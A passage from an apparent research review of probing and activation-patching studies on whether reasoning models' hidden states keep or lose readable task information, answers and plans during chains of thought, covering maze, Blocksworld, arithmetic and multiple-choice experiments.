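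Wikipedia passages on the same subject added almost nothing, so the gain did not come from topic alone. Accuracy barely changed when Wang and Wei deleted sentences that announced the answer, which suggests that the models were not mainly copying a stated conclusion. A chain can therefore help because it brings together relevant words and short phrases, even if the model that reads it cannot follow the steps in order. In Ballon and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, shuffled tokens kept far less of the benefit, perhaps because shuffling pieces of words destroys more than shuffling whole words. Both studies measured answers rather than hidden states, so it remains open whether scrambled chains would raise or lower a probe's accuracy.

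### How much the starting state reveals about the outcome

Zhang and colleagues found that the probe's result before reasoning hardly predicted whether the written answer would be correct. On the reasoning tasks, the AUC for the instruction-tuned model and R1-Distill was between 0.46 and 0.61 before the chain (0.5 is chance) and between 0.62 and 0.95 after it. If the chain only put into words an answer that the model already had, the probe should have predicted correctness before the chain too.

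Zhang and colleagues also correlated the probability of the correct label before the chain with the probability after it. The rank correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 and were lower for R1-Distill than for the instruction-tuned model on every task. They interpret this as a fundamental change in the representation. The statistic doesn't support so strong a claim, because it reduces each hidden state to a single probability. On MuseD, the first probe was also right on almost every problem, which leaves little variation to correlate.

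Their conclusion that the final answer is largely independent of the initial state is also too strong. A probe trained to find the correct answer may miss signs that the model will succeed. Afzal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model would succeed, and these did better than guessing before the model had written anything.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that signs of whether a model will answer correctly become harder to read when it reasons for longer. Linear probes used GPT-OSS-20B's activations before generation to predict whether the majority of five answers would be correct, and their AUC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high setting. Small neural networks trained on the same activations still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so much of the information about the outcome was present before generation, but in a form that a linear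 probe could not use.

### A decision that appears only at the end

An answer can also stay unreadable for most of the chain and become readable only towards the end. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the model's own decision from its hidden states. The AUC was 0.66 before the chain and between 0.64 and 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of its length. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.63, so the hidden states added almost nothing up to that point. At the end of the chain, the probes' AUC was 0.976.

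Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the end of the prompt then predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997. The reasoning version apparently delayed a decision that a model of the same size could make in one pass. The delayed decision was also often wrong. In the main evaluation, the reasoning model stayed silent in 58% of the cases where it should have spoken. These probes therefore predict the model's decision even when it is wrong, whereas Zhang and colleagues track the correct answer.

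The jump at the end is also partly ambiguous, because by then the model has usually written down its reasons, and a probe may just pick up that text. Despite the flat part of the curve, the first half of the chain already pushed the model towards its eventual decision, although a linear probe on one hidden state could not detect this. When Mendi and Bent cut the chain in half and made the model decide, 27.7% of its decisions changed, compared with 40.3% when they replaced the chain with neutral filler of the same length. The curve has only four points within the chain and rests on 196 conversations. Before reasoning, the decision was somewhat more readable in complete conversations than in the short reconstructed ones used for this curve.

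The conversation's type became harder to read during the chain, while the decision became easier to read. There were five types, depending on whether the conversation called for a correction, a definition, data, a source or a synthesis. Probes identified the type with 50.6% balanced accuracy before the chain and 33.5% at its end. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%, so most of the readable information had disappeared. The fall can't be an effect of applying an old probe to new states, because separate probes were trained at each position. The exact figures are uncertain, since the test set had only about 60 conversations.

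### How often models abandon a correct answer

A fall in readability would be more worrying if models often reached the right answer and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often this happens in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from MATH. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain and forced an answer from the copy, leaving the original undisturbed. For each chain with a correct forced answer in its first 2,048 tokens, they had the model continue four times from the first point where the forced answer was correct.

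This gave 379 points. At 348, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. At 18, one did not, and at 13, at least two did not. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% at all other points.

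Zhou and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The commitment, $\pi_t$, is the probability that an answer forced at step $t$ is correct. The verdict, $\Phi_t$, is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping at step $t$ improves accuracy by $\pi_t - \Phi_t$ on average. A probe that predicts final success estimates only the verdict, and a perfect estimate has no predictable trend:

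$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{the chain up to } t] = \Phi_t$$

The forecast already reflects the likely effect of the remaining reasoning, so its average stays level whether that reasoning improves the current answer or damages it. A stable forecast of success is therefore not evidence that the current answer is stable.

Zhou and colleagues also found that short chains dropping out of the average biased their results. Among the chains still running, the small model's forced-answer accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points when they compared the same chains at successive positions, but the loss of chains that had finished early, which were more often correct, lowered the average by 16.8 points. For the 7B version, accuracy fell by 4.4 points overall, with a 20.0-point rise within the same chains and a 24.4-point drop from the loss of finished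 chains. Dropout cannot explain every such decline. *Reasoning Theater* measured position as a fraction of each chain, which keeps short chains in the average, and still found that forced-answer accuracy fell in the second half of the chain for two larger distilled models.

These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, the answer became easier to read during the chain. They don't show what happens on MuseD, because Zhou and colleagues tested no deduction puzzles and measured answers rather than hidden states.

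One of their experiments shows how a correct answer can seem lost when the model can still recover it. At 90 of the points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that there was an error and giving a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it gave the correct answer in 32.2% of cases and the inserted wrong answer in 64.4%. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the misleading sentence.

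## Does a readable map of the problem survive the reasoning?

The prompt describes the maze in full, so the model only has to keep that information available while it reasons, whereas it has to work out an answer. In the most direct test so far, the map was harder to read after the reasoning than before it, although the model usually chose a correct move. In another puzzle, a model had to work out what the disguised words in its instructions meant, and its representations of those words became more consistent as it reasoned.

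### A map before and after reasoning

In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B moved one cell at a time and saw the whole grid at every turn. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. A search algorithm determined which moves were optimal. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

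The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. Its chains were therefore probably short, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens over many thousands of tokens.

Before the reasoning, the two-layer probe labelled around 70% of cells correctly across grid sizes, far more than the linear probe. It found most goals and 72–100% of agent cells, depending on grid size, but was less reliable on walls. It also tended to label neighbouring cells as the agent or goal, which blurred the map. Cells it labelled as the goal were on average 0.78 steps from the real goal on 7×7 grids and 2.33 steps on 15×15 grids.

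The fall from 75% to 60% after the reasoning affected several kinds of cell. The probe found fewer of the agent, goal and open cells, and a larger share of its agent and goal labels were wrong. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart.

A badly placed cut-off, like the one in the Sudoku probes, does not easily explain this pattern. A probe that applied the goal label too freely would find more goals but also mislabel more of the other cells as goals. This probe found fewer goals, and its goal labels were correct less often. After reasoning, the hidden states therefore separate goals from other cells less well in the directions the probe uses. The researchers apparently did not retrain the probe, so the hidden states may still separate goals from other cells in other directions.

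Overall accuracy is a crude measure of the map. In the paper's example grids, the outer ring is always wall, and the probe receives the coordinates of each cell. On an empty 11×11 grid, the probe could label 119 of the 121 cells correctly without any information from the model. Accuracy on the agent and goal is a better measure because the probe can't locate them from coordinates alone.

How readable the map is also depends on the layer. At the end of the prompt, it was more readable in layer 15, which the main experiments used, than in layer 23. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other spatial tasks, where probes did best in the middle layers and much worse in the final ones. Part of the drop at layer 15 could therefore be due to the map moving to another layer.

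Arghal and colleagues do not report the drop separately for correct and wrong moves, but their figures suggest that it occurred on correct moves too. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal. Suppose that the probe's accuracy went from 75% to zero on all the other moves. The average would then fall by only

$$0.13 \times 75 \approx 10 \text{ points},$$

and the actual fall was 15. The remaining 5 points must come from correct moves, provided that the probing experiment used a similar mix of grids.

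### From later moves to the next one

To test whether the hidden states also contain a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the three formatting tokens before or after the reasoning. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its guess for one move to work out the next. The labels were the moves the agent went on to make, optimal or not. The table shows how often the transformer got every move right up to a given point.

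| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| First four | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

These figures are from the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The higher first-move figures given earlier, 41.5% and 66.5%, are from another version, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

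The later moves became harder to decode after reasoning, by more than the table's drop from 13% to 9% indicates. When the decoder had the first move right, it also had the next three right about 32% of the time before reasoning (13/40.3) and 17% after it (9/53.9). Arghal and colleagues appear to have trained a separate decoder for each stage. If so, a change of encoding is a less likely explanation for this decline than for the map's.

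Reasoning therefore made the agent's next move easier for the probes to read, and the layout of the grid and the agent's later moves harder to read. The probes' ability to estimate the distance to the goal changed little. The two-layer probe's average error fell from 3.16 to 2.67 steps, but the share of the variation in distance that it explained also fell, from 0.40 to 0.36.

After the reasoning, the decoder identified even the next move only 53.9% of the time, although by then the model usually gives one move a probability close to 1. The model still has to write a few formatting tokens before it names the move, and it can retrieve the decision from its chain of thought at that point. The same could be true of the map. If the formatting tokens do not contain a decision the model has already made, failing to decode the goal's location from them is weak evidence that the model can no longer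 use that location.

The agent's moves also suggest that the probe recovers only part of the map, even before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues compared these moves with the best moves on the decoded map. When the agent's move was wrong on the decoded map, it was still right in the real maze 61% of the time on the largest grids and 87% on the smallest, so in these cases the model had better information than the probe could recover.

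The opposite comparison gives some support to the decoded map. In the most maze-like grids, 37% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map, compared with 88% in grids with few walls. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good.

Replacing hidden states in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that the probes read. So the readable map in layer 15 does not determine the move on its own.

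### Other boards and puzzles

No published experiment appears to have tracked a readable map of a whole board or grid through a reasoning model's written chain, position by position, and reported the solved problems separately. The claim that this map becomes less readable when the model succeeds rests mainly on measurements of one model at two points.

The closest evidence to a full curve comes from Sudoku, and it suggests the opposite. The transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow trained completed 97.5% of test grids correctly, and its middle layers kept the row, column and box information readable while it filled in the grid. However, this small model was trained only on Sudoku solutions, and each step in its "chain" is a move that fills a cell. Every move depends on the current board, whereas a general reasoning model may write for a long time about something that needs only part of the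 problem's current state.

Some systems reason in hidden vectors without writing text. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes one that solves a Sudoku while gradually turning noise into an image of the completed grid. At the first step, a probe's accuracy at reading the digits rose from 66.2% to 89.1% as the system reasoned for longer. In the middle of the process, accuracy exceeded 95%, and more reasoning barely changed it. The system has to work out the digits in the empty cells, so this curve resembles those for answers more than those for a map the system is given.

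Two other experiments account for whether the model succeeded, but neither settles whether a readable map survives. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares solved and failed Sudokus over 16 rounds of hidden computation. It measures how far the internal state moves in each round and how closely it matches its final form, but not whether a probe can read the board. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained probes only on correctly answered arithmetic problems. In a two-step calculation, the intermediate result was highly readable throughout the model's six hidden "thoughts", but a single number that the next step needs is much easier to keep than a whole board.

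A chess experiment shows that the board can be missing from such thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a model with four silent thought positions before its answer. Readings of the vectors there were largely incoherent and hardly changed from one board to another, and the model's behaviour did not depend on the vectors' specific content. If a researcher had looked only at those positions, the model would have seemed to have no map.

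*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much the choice of positions can matter. The ordinary language model Qwen2.5-7B read short stories in which people walk between rooms and carry objects, and Liu tried to recover every object's location after each sentence from the model's hidden states. A decoder that treated each sentence separately located the objects correctly 46.2% of the time. A decoder that carried its estimates forward from sentence to sentence reached 98.1% on the same hidden states, and 97.3% when it used only the sentences up to the current one.

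The difference arose because most sentences change only one fact. If Mary walks to the garden, the hidden state at the end of that sentence may show her new location but little about John's. The second decoder learned when to update a location and when to keep the old one. It therefore did part of the tracking, so the result is not evidence that the model itself maintained a complete map. But the information was available across the text, even though any single position seemed to contain less than half of it. The grid-world probes read only the formatting tokens at the two ends of the chain, so they would miss a map spread out in this way.

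### When representations become clearer

In the clearest contrary case, a model's representations of a problem improved during a long chain of thought. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team, on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The model solved 96% of ordinary four-block puzzles.

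They then gave it a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are the same, but every action and relation has an unrelated name. For instance, "pick up" becomes "attack", and "is on top of" becomes "craves". The model has to work out what "attack" does from the list of conditions and effects in the prompt. With this set of names, its accuracy fell to 33%, and its chains grew from about 3,600 tokens to about 16,000.

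The researchers created 14 more sets of names. Accuracy was lowest, at 5%, with gardening words such as "plant" and "harvest", whose usual meanings are related. It was 65% with random strings, because the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names directly. The researchers left the random strings out of their analysis of representations.

To measure what an action word meant to the model, they averaged the hidden states wherever that word appeared in a window of 100 tokens, over many chains. They then subtracted the average for all four actions:

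$$\tilde r_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}$$

The result is a vector for what distinguishes one action from the other three. If the model represents only the everyday meanings of the words, the vectors for "attack" and its counterpart in another set of names should have little in common. They should become similar if the model represents what the actions do.

Vectors for the same action became more similar during the chain. This similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, when the model typically moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. Different actions grew further apart when compared with vectors averaged over all the sets of names. The vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary Blocksworld. The representations therefore became more abstract, depending less on the particular word and more on its role in the puzzle.

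This process does not require a reasoning model. When QwQ's base model read the chains that QwQ had written, its vectors converged in almost the same way, but slightly more slowly. A distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters also showed the pattern, although it solved only 8% of the disguised puzzles, so clearer representations of the actions are far from enough to solve the problem. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result on other tasks, where models formed representations from their context but could not use them flexibly. Even frontier reasoning models did much worse when they had to learn a two-dimensional grid.

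### Do the later versions help?

To test whether the clearer representations contribute to success, Kharlapenko and colleagues took action and relation vectors from the 7,000-token point of chains that had solved their puzzles. They injected these vectors much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, in chains for 100 other puzzles. Wherever the word for action $a$ appeared, they mixed the vector $v_a$ into the hidden state $h$ at one layer,

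$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v_a,$$

and rescaled the result to the original length of $h$.

Across 14 sets of names, injecting vectors at layer 20 raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the vectors came from the same set of names, and by 1.8 points when they were averaged over all sets. At layer 40, the averaged vectors raised accuracy by 1.4 points. These were the only statistically significant results out of eight, from two kinds of vector tested at four layers each. None would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

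The largest gain was 11 points, for the "attack" set, which started at 33%. That gain is the best of four layers, so it probably overstates the typical benefit even for those names. For several other sets, the best gain was 2 points or less.

One would expect small gains from this design. Without any intervention, the model develops similar representations several thousand tokens later, so the injection tests only whether it helps to have them sooner. Subtracting the vectors is a more direct test of whether the model needs them. When the researchers did this between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower than when they subtracted the vectors of the wrong actions.

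In control experiments, injecting random vectors into the first ten layers also improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words. In a smaller test at layer 30 and above, vectors for the wrong actions helped about as much as the right ones. The model also stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers replaced the vectors for all the actions with a single vector. The refined representations therefore probably make a real but small contribution, and they account for little of the gap between 33% and 96%.

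### Keeping a layout and working out a meaning

The simplest explanation for the opposite results is that the model has to infer more in Mystery Blocksworld than in the maze. The maze prompt states where the goal is, and the model only has to keep that information available. The Mystery Blocksworld prompt gives the rules for "attack", but the model has to work out how the action can be used. Reasoning can therefore add information about how to use "attack", but almost none about where the goal is. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who used probes and found that answers became easier to read on hard puzzles but harder to read on a deduction task where they were readable from the start.

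However, the experiments also differ in almost everything else.

| | Maze | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort | QwQ-32B |
| Information | Contents of each cell | Roles of the action words |
| Where researchers read it | Formatting tokens before and after the chain | The action words inside the chain |
| Measure | Accuracy of a trained probe on single mazes | Similarity of vectors averaged over many chains |
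| Result | Less readable | More consistent |

Where the researchers read the information may matter most. When QwQ writes "attack", the meaning of that word affects what it should write next, but at the formatting tokens after the maze reasoning, the model has little use for the contents of an individual cell. If Arghal and colleagues had read the goal's location at mentions of the goal in the chain, they might have found no decline, and the role of "attack" might be hard to read at a formatting token.

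The measures are not equivalent either. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged hidden states over many chains, which removed most of what was specific to each puzzle, including where each block was. Their vectors could therefore converge even if the model lost track of the blocks. They also computed their similarity curves from all the puzzles, and used only solved ones for the vectors they injected. So the study contains no evidence about whether a puzzle's layout stays readable, in solved problems or in general.

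A comparison within the maze experiment avoids most of these differences, because the model and the tokens are the same. The given layout became less readable, while the next move, which the model had to work out, became more readable. Later moves became less readable, even though the model had to work them out too. The distinction between given and derived information therefore explains only part of the pattern. Whether the model is about to use the information also seems to matter.

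Tracking a state that changes combines the two demands. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The prompt gave each lock's initial state. Later messages announced that a lock had been switched but not whether it was now open or closed, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks became less reliable after a switch and favoured the outdated state. It tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning and in 1.4–2.3% with it. The full history was in the prompt in both conditions, so the improvement came from using that information when it acted. The researchers did not probe the lock states at successive points in the chain, so it is unknown whether the current state stayed readable until the agent acted.

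## Is the state lost, or stored in a form the probe misses?

Strictly speaking, a language model may lose almost no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs lead to different hidden states, so someone could in principle reconstruct the input from them. If so, the goal's location could still be recovered from the hidden state 3,000 tokens into the maze reasoning. But the information might survive only as differences between hidden states that are too small for a probe or the model's own later layers to use, so whether it is lost depends on what is reading it.

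V-information is a measure that takes the reader into account. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes it as the information that a limited set of predictors can use. For a hidden state $Z$, a fact $Y$ and a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it sees $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $Z$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary Shannon information, which processing can never increase. For a limited set, computation can increase it. The premises of a logic puzzle already determine the answer, for example, but a linear classifier may be unable to read it until the model has worked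 it out.

Usable information can also fall while the Shannon information stays the same, so even a drop in a newly trained probe's accuracy shows only that probes of that type can extract less.

### A different form

In one study of arithmetic, the result depended on the type of probe. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the small model Gemma 2 2B additions such as "327+471". They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the sum the model was about to write. One probe computed a single number from the hidden state and rounded it to the nearest digit. It did poorly in every layer, while three other probes reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers.

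One of those three was a circular probe, which projects the hidden state $h$ onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

The digits then lie around a circle like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. No straight axis can put them in order. Along the axis through 0, for instance, 1 and 9 have the same coordinate, $\cos 36° \approx 0.81$.

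The other two successful probes were a small neural network and the standard linear classifier described earlier. The classifier has separate weights for each digit, so it also works when the digits are arranged on a circle. The failure therefore casts doubt only on probes that treat a digit as a quantity.

The same probes give some evidence that information can keep its form when the context changes. Sun and colleagues also had the model solve word problems with a chain of simple equations. Probes trained on the bare additions still detected, with over 80% accuracy, whether the model was getting an equation in the chain right.

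*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a short workshop paper from 2026, reports a larger effect of geometry in a reasoning model. A circle's circumference grows in proportion to its radius in flat (Euclidean) space but exponentially in hyperbolic space, which leaves room for a tree whose branches keep dividing. The experiment used logic problems with one to five steps. Each probe mapped hidden states to points in a five-dimensional space, so that the distance between two points would match the difference in reasoning depth between the two states.

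The author's summary, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives the correlations between predicted and true distances. In the final layer of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters, the correlation was 0.488 for the flat probe and 0.967 for the hyperbolic one. In an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, the flat probe reached 0.955. The flat probe also reached about 0.97 in the reasoning model up to layer 21 of 28.

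The need for room to branch can't explain this gap, because the problems were unbranched chains, which fit equally well in either space. The author suggests that the reasoning model compresses its hidden states more strongly in the final layer. Their effective number of dimensions fell by 43% between layers 25 and 27. The lengths of the vectors also became much more variable, and the probe rescaled distances to keep its calculations stable, so the rescaling may account for some of the advantage. Using a flat probe on vectors of equal length would help test this.

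These correlations compare layers rather than positions in the generated text. They could matter for the decline Zhang and colleagues found on a deduction task, because those probes used the final layer and the decline was largest in reasoning models. But a linear classifier could recover the answer almost perfectly from that layer before the chain began, so geometry could explain the later decline only if it changed as the chain grew. Apparently nobody has tested whether it does.

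A direction in the hidden states can reverse its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general questions. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot gradually came to claim, for instance, that it was conscious. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, it classified true answers as false and false answers as true.

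Such a reversal can look like a loss when a researcher averages over questions. Suppose a yes-or-no probe is right 90% of the time, and then the direction flips for half the questions. Average accuracy becomes

$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 50\%,$$

the same as guessing, although each half is as readable as before. Separate curves for each kind of question would expose the flip, because accuracy far below chance is itself a sign of information. The probe alone can't determine whether the model has changed its code or now treats the false answer as true. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes may come from the model playing a role that the conversation suggests.

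A more general test for re-encoding comes from research on training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes two ways in which probes stopped working as a model's weights changed. In one, the training objective pushed each hidden state towards a reconstruction of itself. Fresh probes also lost accuracy, so Dingeto concluded that the information was gone. In the other, ordinary continued training brought old probes close to chance within 1,500 steps, but the information was still there. Dingeto recovered it with an affine map,

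$$\hat{h}_{\text{old}} = A\,h_{\text{new}} + c,$$

which he fitted to pairs of hidden states from the same inputs, without any labels. The old probes regained their full performance on the mapped states in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost.

Researchers could use the same method on the mazes. They would fit an affine map from the states after reasoning to the states before it on some of the mazes, apply it to the rest, and run the original two-layer probe on the results. If accuracy rose from 60% back to 75%, re-encoding would explain the drop. If it didn't, the information might still be there, but re-encoded in a way that no affine map can undo.

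### A different place

Attention probes test whether the information is at other positions. Such a probe learns which hidden states to weight most heavily, mixes them and classifies the result. In a simple version,

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(u \cdot h_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(u \cdot h_r)}, \qquad p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_s h_s + b\Big)_y$$

where $h_s$ is the hidden state at position $s$ in one layer, and training adjusts $u$, $W$ and $b$.

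*Reasoning Theater* used attention probes to predict the answer that DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to four-option multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions, while the best linear probe on single tokens was right 31.9% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the ability to combine positions does not by itself explain the high score.

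A last-token probe can miss information the model can still retrieve, because most tokens in a chain have little to do with the answer. Suppose the model settles on option B while it reads the question, then writes several hundred tokens about the history of a term. The vectors at those tokens need not represent B, since the model can retrieve it later from earlier positions. A last-token probe would show B disappearing and perhaps reappearing near the end, although the model could have retrieved it throughout. An attention probe can detect B during this stretch because it can also read the earlier positions where B was represented.

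On the easy questions, the probe could often read the final answer before the reasoning began. In 215 of 522 responses, it started with at least 90% confidence in one option and never fell below that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions, its accuracy started low and rose gradually. The probe also tracked changes in the model's answer during reasoning. On a question about Python, it predicted the answer for Python 2 until the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and then switched.

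In the two larger distilled models, the attention probe's accuracy did not show the late fall seen in forced-answer accuracy. The probe could therefore still read the final answer from the context when the model failed to give it on demand. *Reasoning Theater* suggests that a forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model is considering at that moment.

The best tokens to probe can depend on the layer. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* reports that, in the final layer of the distilled DeepSeek model, the hyperbolic probe reached a correlation of 0.871 on words such as "wait" and "therefore", compared with 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. In the middle layers, those words gave worse results than the average. A researcher who chooses the tokens in advance could therefore conclude that the state was lost when it had only moved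 to other tokens.

An attention probe has an unfair advantage on a static state such as the maze, because it can always read the goal from the unchanged vectors at the prompt. A probe restricted to positions in the chain would be more informative, because it would succeed only if the model had carried the goal's location into its reasoning, whether in its hidden states or in the text.

### Moving a hidden state into another run

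Activation patching tests what a model can do with a hidden state. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model to solve a problem step by step, and save the hidden states at every token of the chain.
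2. Give it the same problem with an instruction to write only the final answer.
3. At the last token of this second prompt, replace the hidden state at one layer with a saved state from the same layer.
4. Let the model continue normally, and check its answer.

They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers. Without patching, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly when it had to answer directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems. For Qwen, the figures were 19.8%, 89.2% and 99.7%.

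The recovery rates near 100% are less impressive than they look, because a typical chain allows almost 3,000 patches and only one has to work. Single patches succeeded roughly 20–35% of the time on average, depending on the layer. Some patches also work simply because they disturb the model. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the saved vectors in successful patches with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of them still led to the correct answer.

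Failed chains often contained useful states too. For 205 of the 211 problems that Llama's chain got wrong, at least one patch recovered the correct answer. But successful patches were rarer in these chains, with a median of 8% of patches succeeding per problem.

Patches from later in the chain also worked less often. For Llama, 33.6% of patches from the first quarter worked, compared with 22.0% from the last quarter, and Qwen showed a similar decline. The outputs suggest an explanation other than degradation. Patches from the first quarter more often led the model to write out a full solution, despite the instruction to give only the answer. The model could solve the problem from its prompt, so the patched vector may have done little more than trigger reasoning.

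When the model wrote only an answer, the trend went the other way, and the share of patches that succeeded rose from 9.1% in the first quarter of the chain to 15.3% in the last. Later states also recovered the most problems when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens. The answer therefore seems to become more available as the chain goes on, while the ability to start a fresh solution declines.

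In a second study, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about common sense. On average, only 17% of Llama's saved states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states ($c^+$) and the unsuccessful ones ($c^-$) and computed a direction,

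$$d \propto c^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}c^-.$$

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with a full chain of thought. The models wrote only about 19 tokens per question. With this change, Llama correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without a chain of thought, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of its own.

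However, the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", every patch that produces "true" counts as a success, and the direction may do little more than push the model towards that word. The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. On one set of multi-step calculations, Llama almost never answered correctly without a chain, but with the directions it wrote brief working and answered more accurately than with its normal chains.

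Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a whole task, but this was no more accurate than direct answering. Training a model to predict each direction from the prompt didn't help either. The results therefore show that one altered vector can lead these models to the right answer, but not that anyone could find that vector without already knowing the answer.

Both studies used ordinary instruction-tuned models. In both, the second run had the whole question in its context, so neither study can establish that a patched vector contains a description of the problem. A stricter test for the maze would take the vector from after the reasoning, patch it into a run whose prompt contains a different maze, and ask where the goal is. If the model gave the goal's location in the original maze, that information must have come from the vector.

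### A readable signal that may do no work

A probe can read some information that has no influence on the output, such as the counts in the final layer of the image models described earlier. If a signal like this faded during a chain of thought, the probe's accuracy would fall but the reasoning would not get worse.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models contain a signal about their own mistakes. They trained a linear probe on the last hidden state of a finished chain to predict whether its answer was wrong. On new mathematics problems, the probe's AUC was about 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. After only the first reasoning step, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step.

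To test whether the signal affects the reasoning, they took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, and blended hidden states from a correct chain into a new attempt:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero with an equal blend and to 35% with full replacement. The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

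The collapse is poor evidence for that conclusion. An average of two hidden states from different texts may be unlike any state the model normally produces, so the patch could have broken the model whether or not the error signal matters. The equal blend did more damage than full replacement, which fits this explanation.

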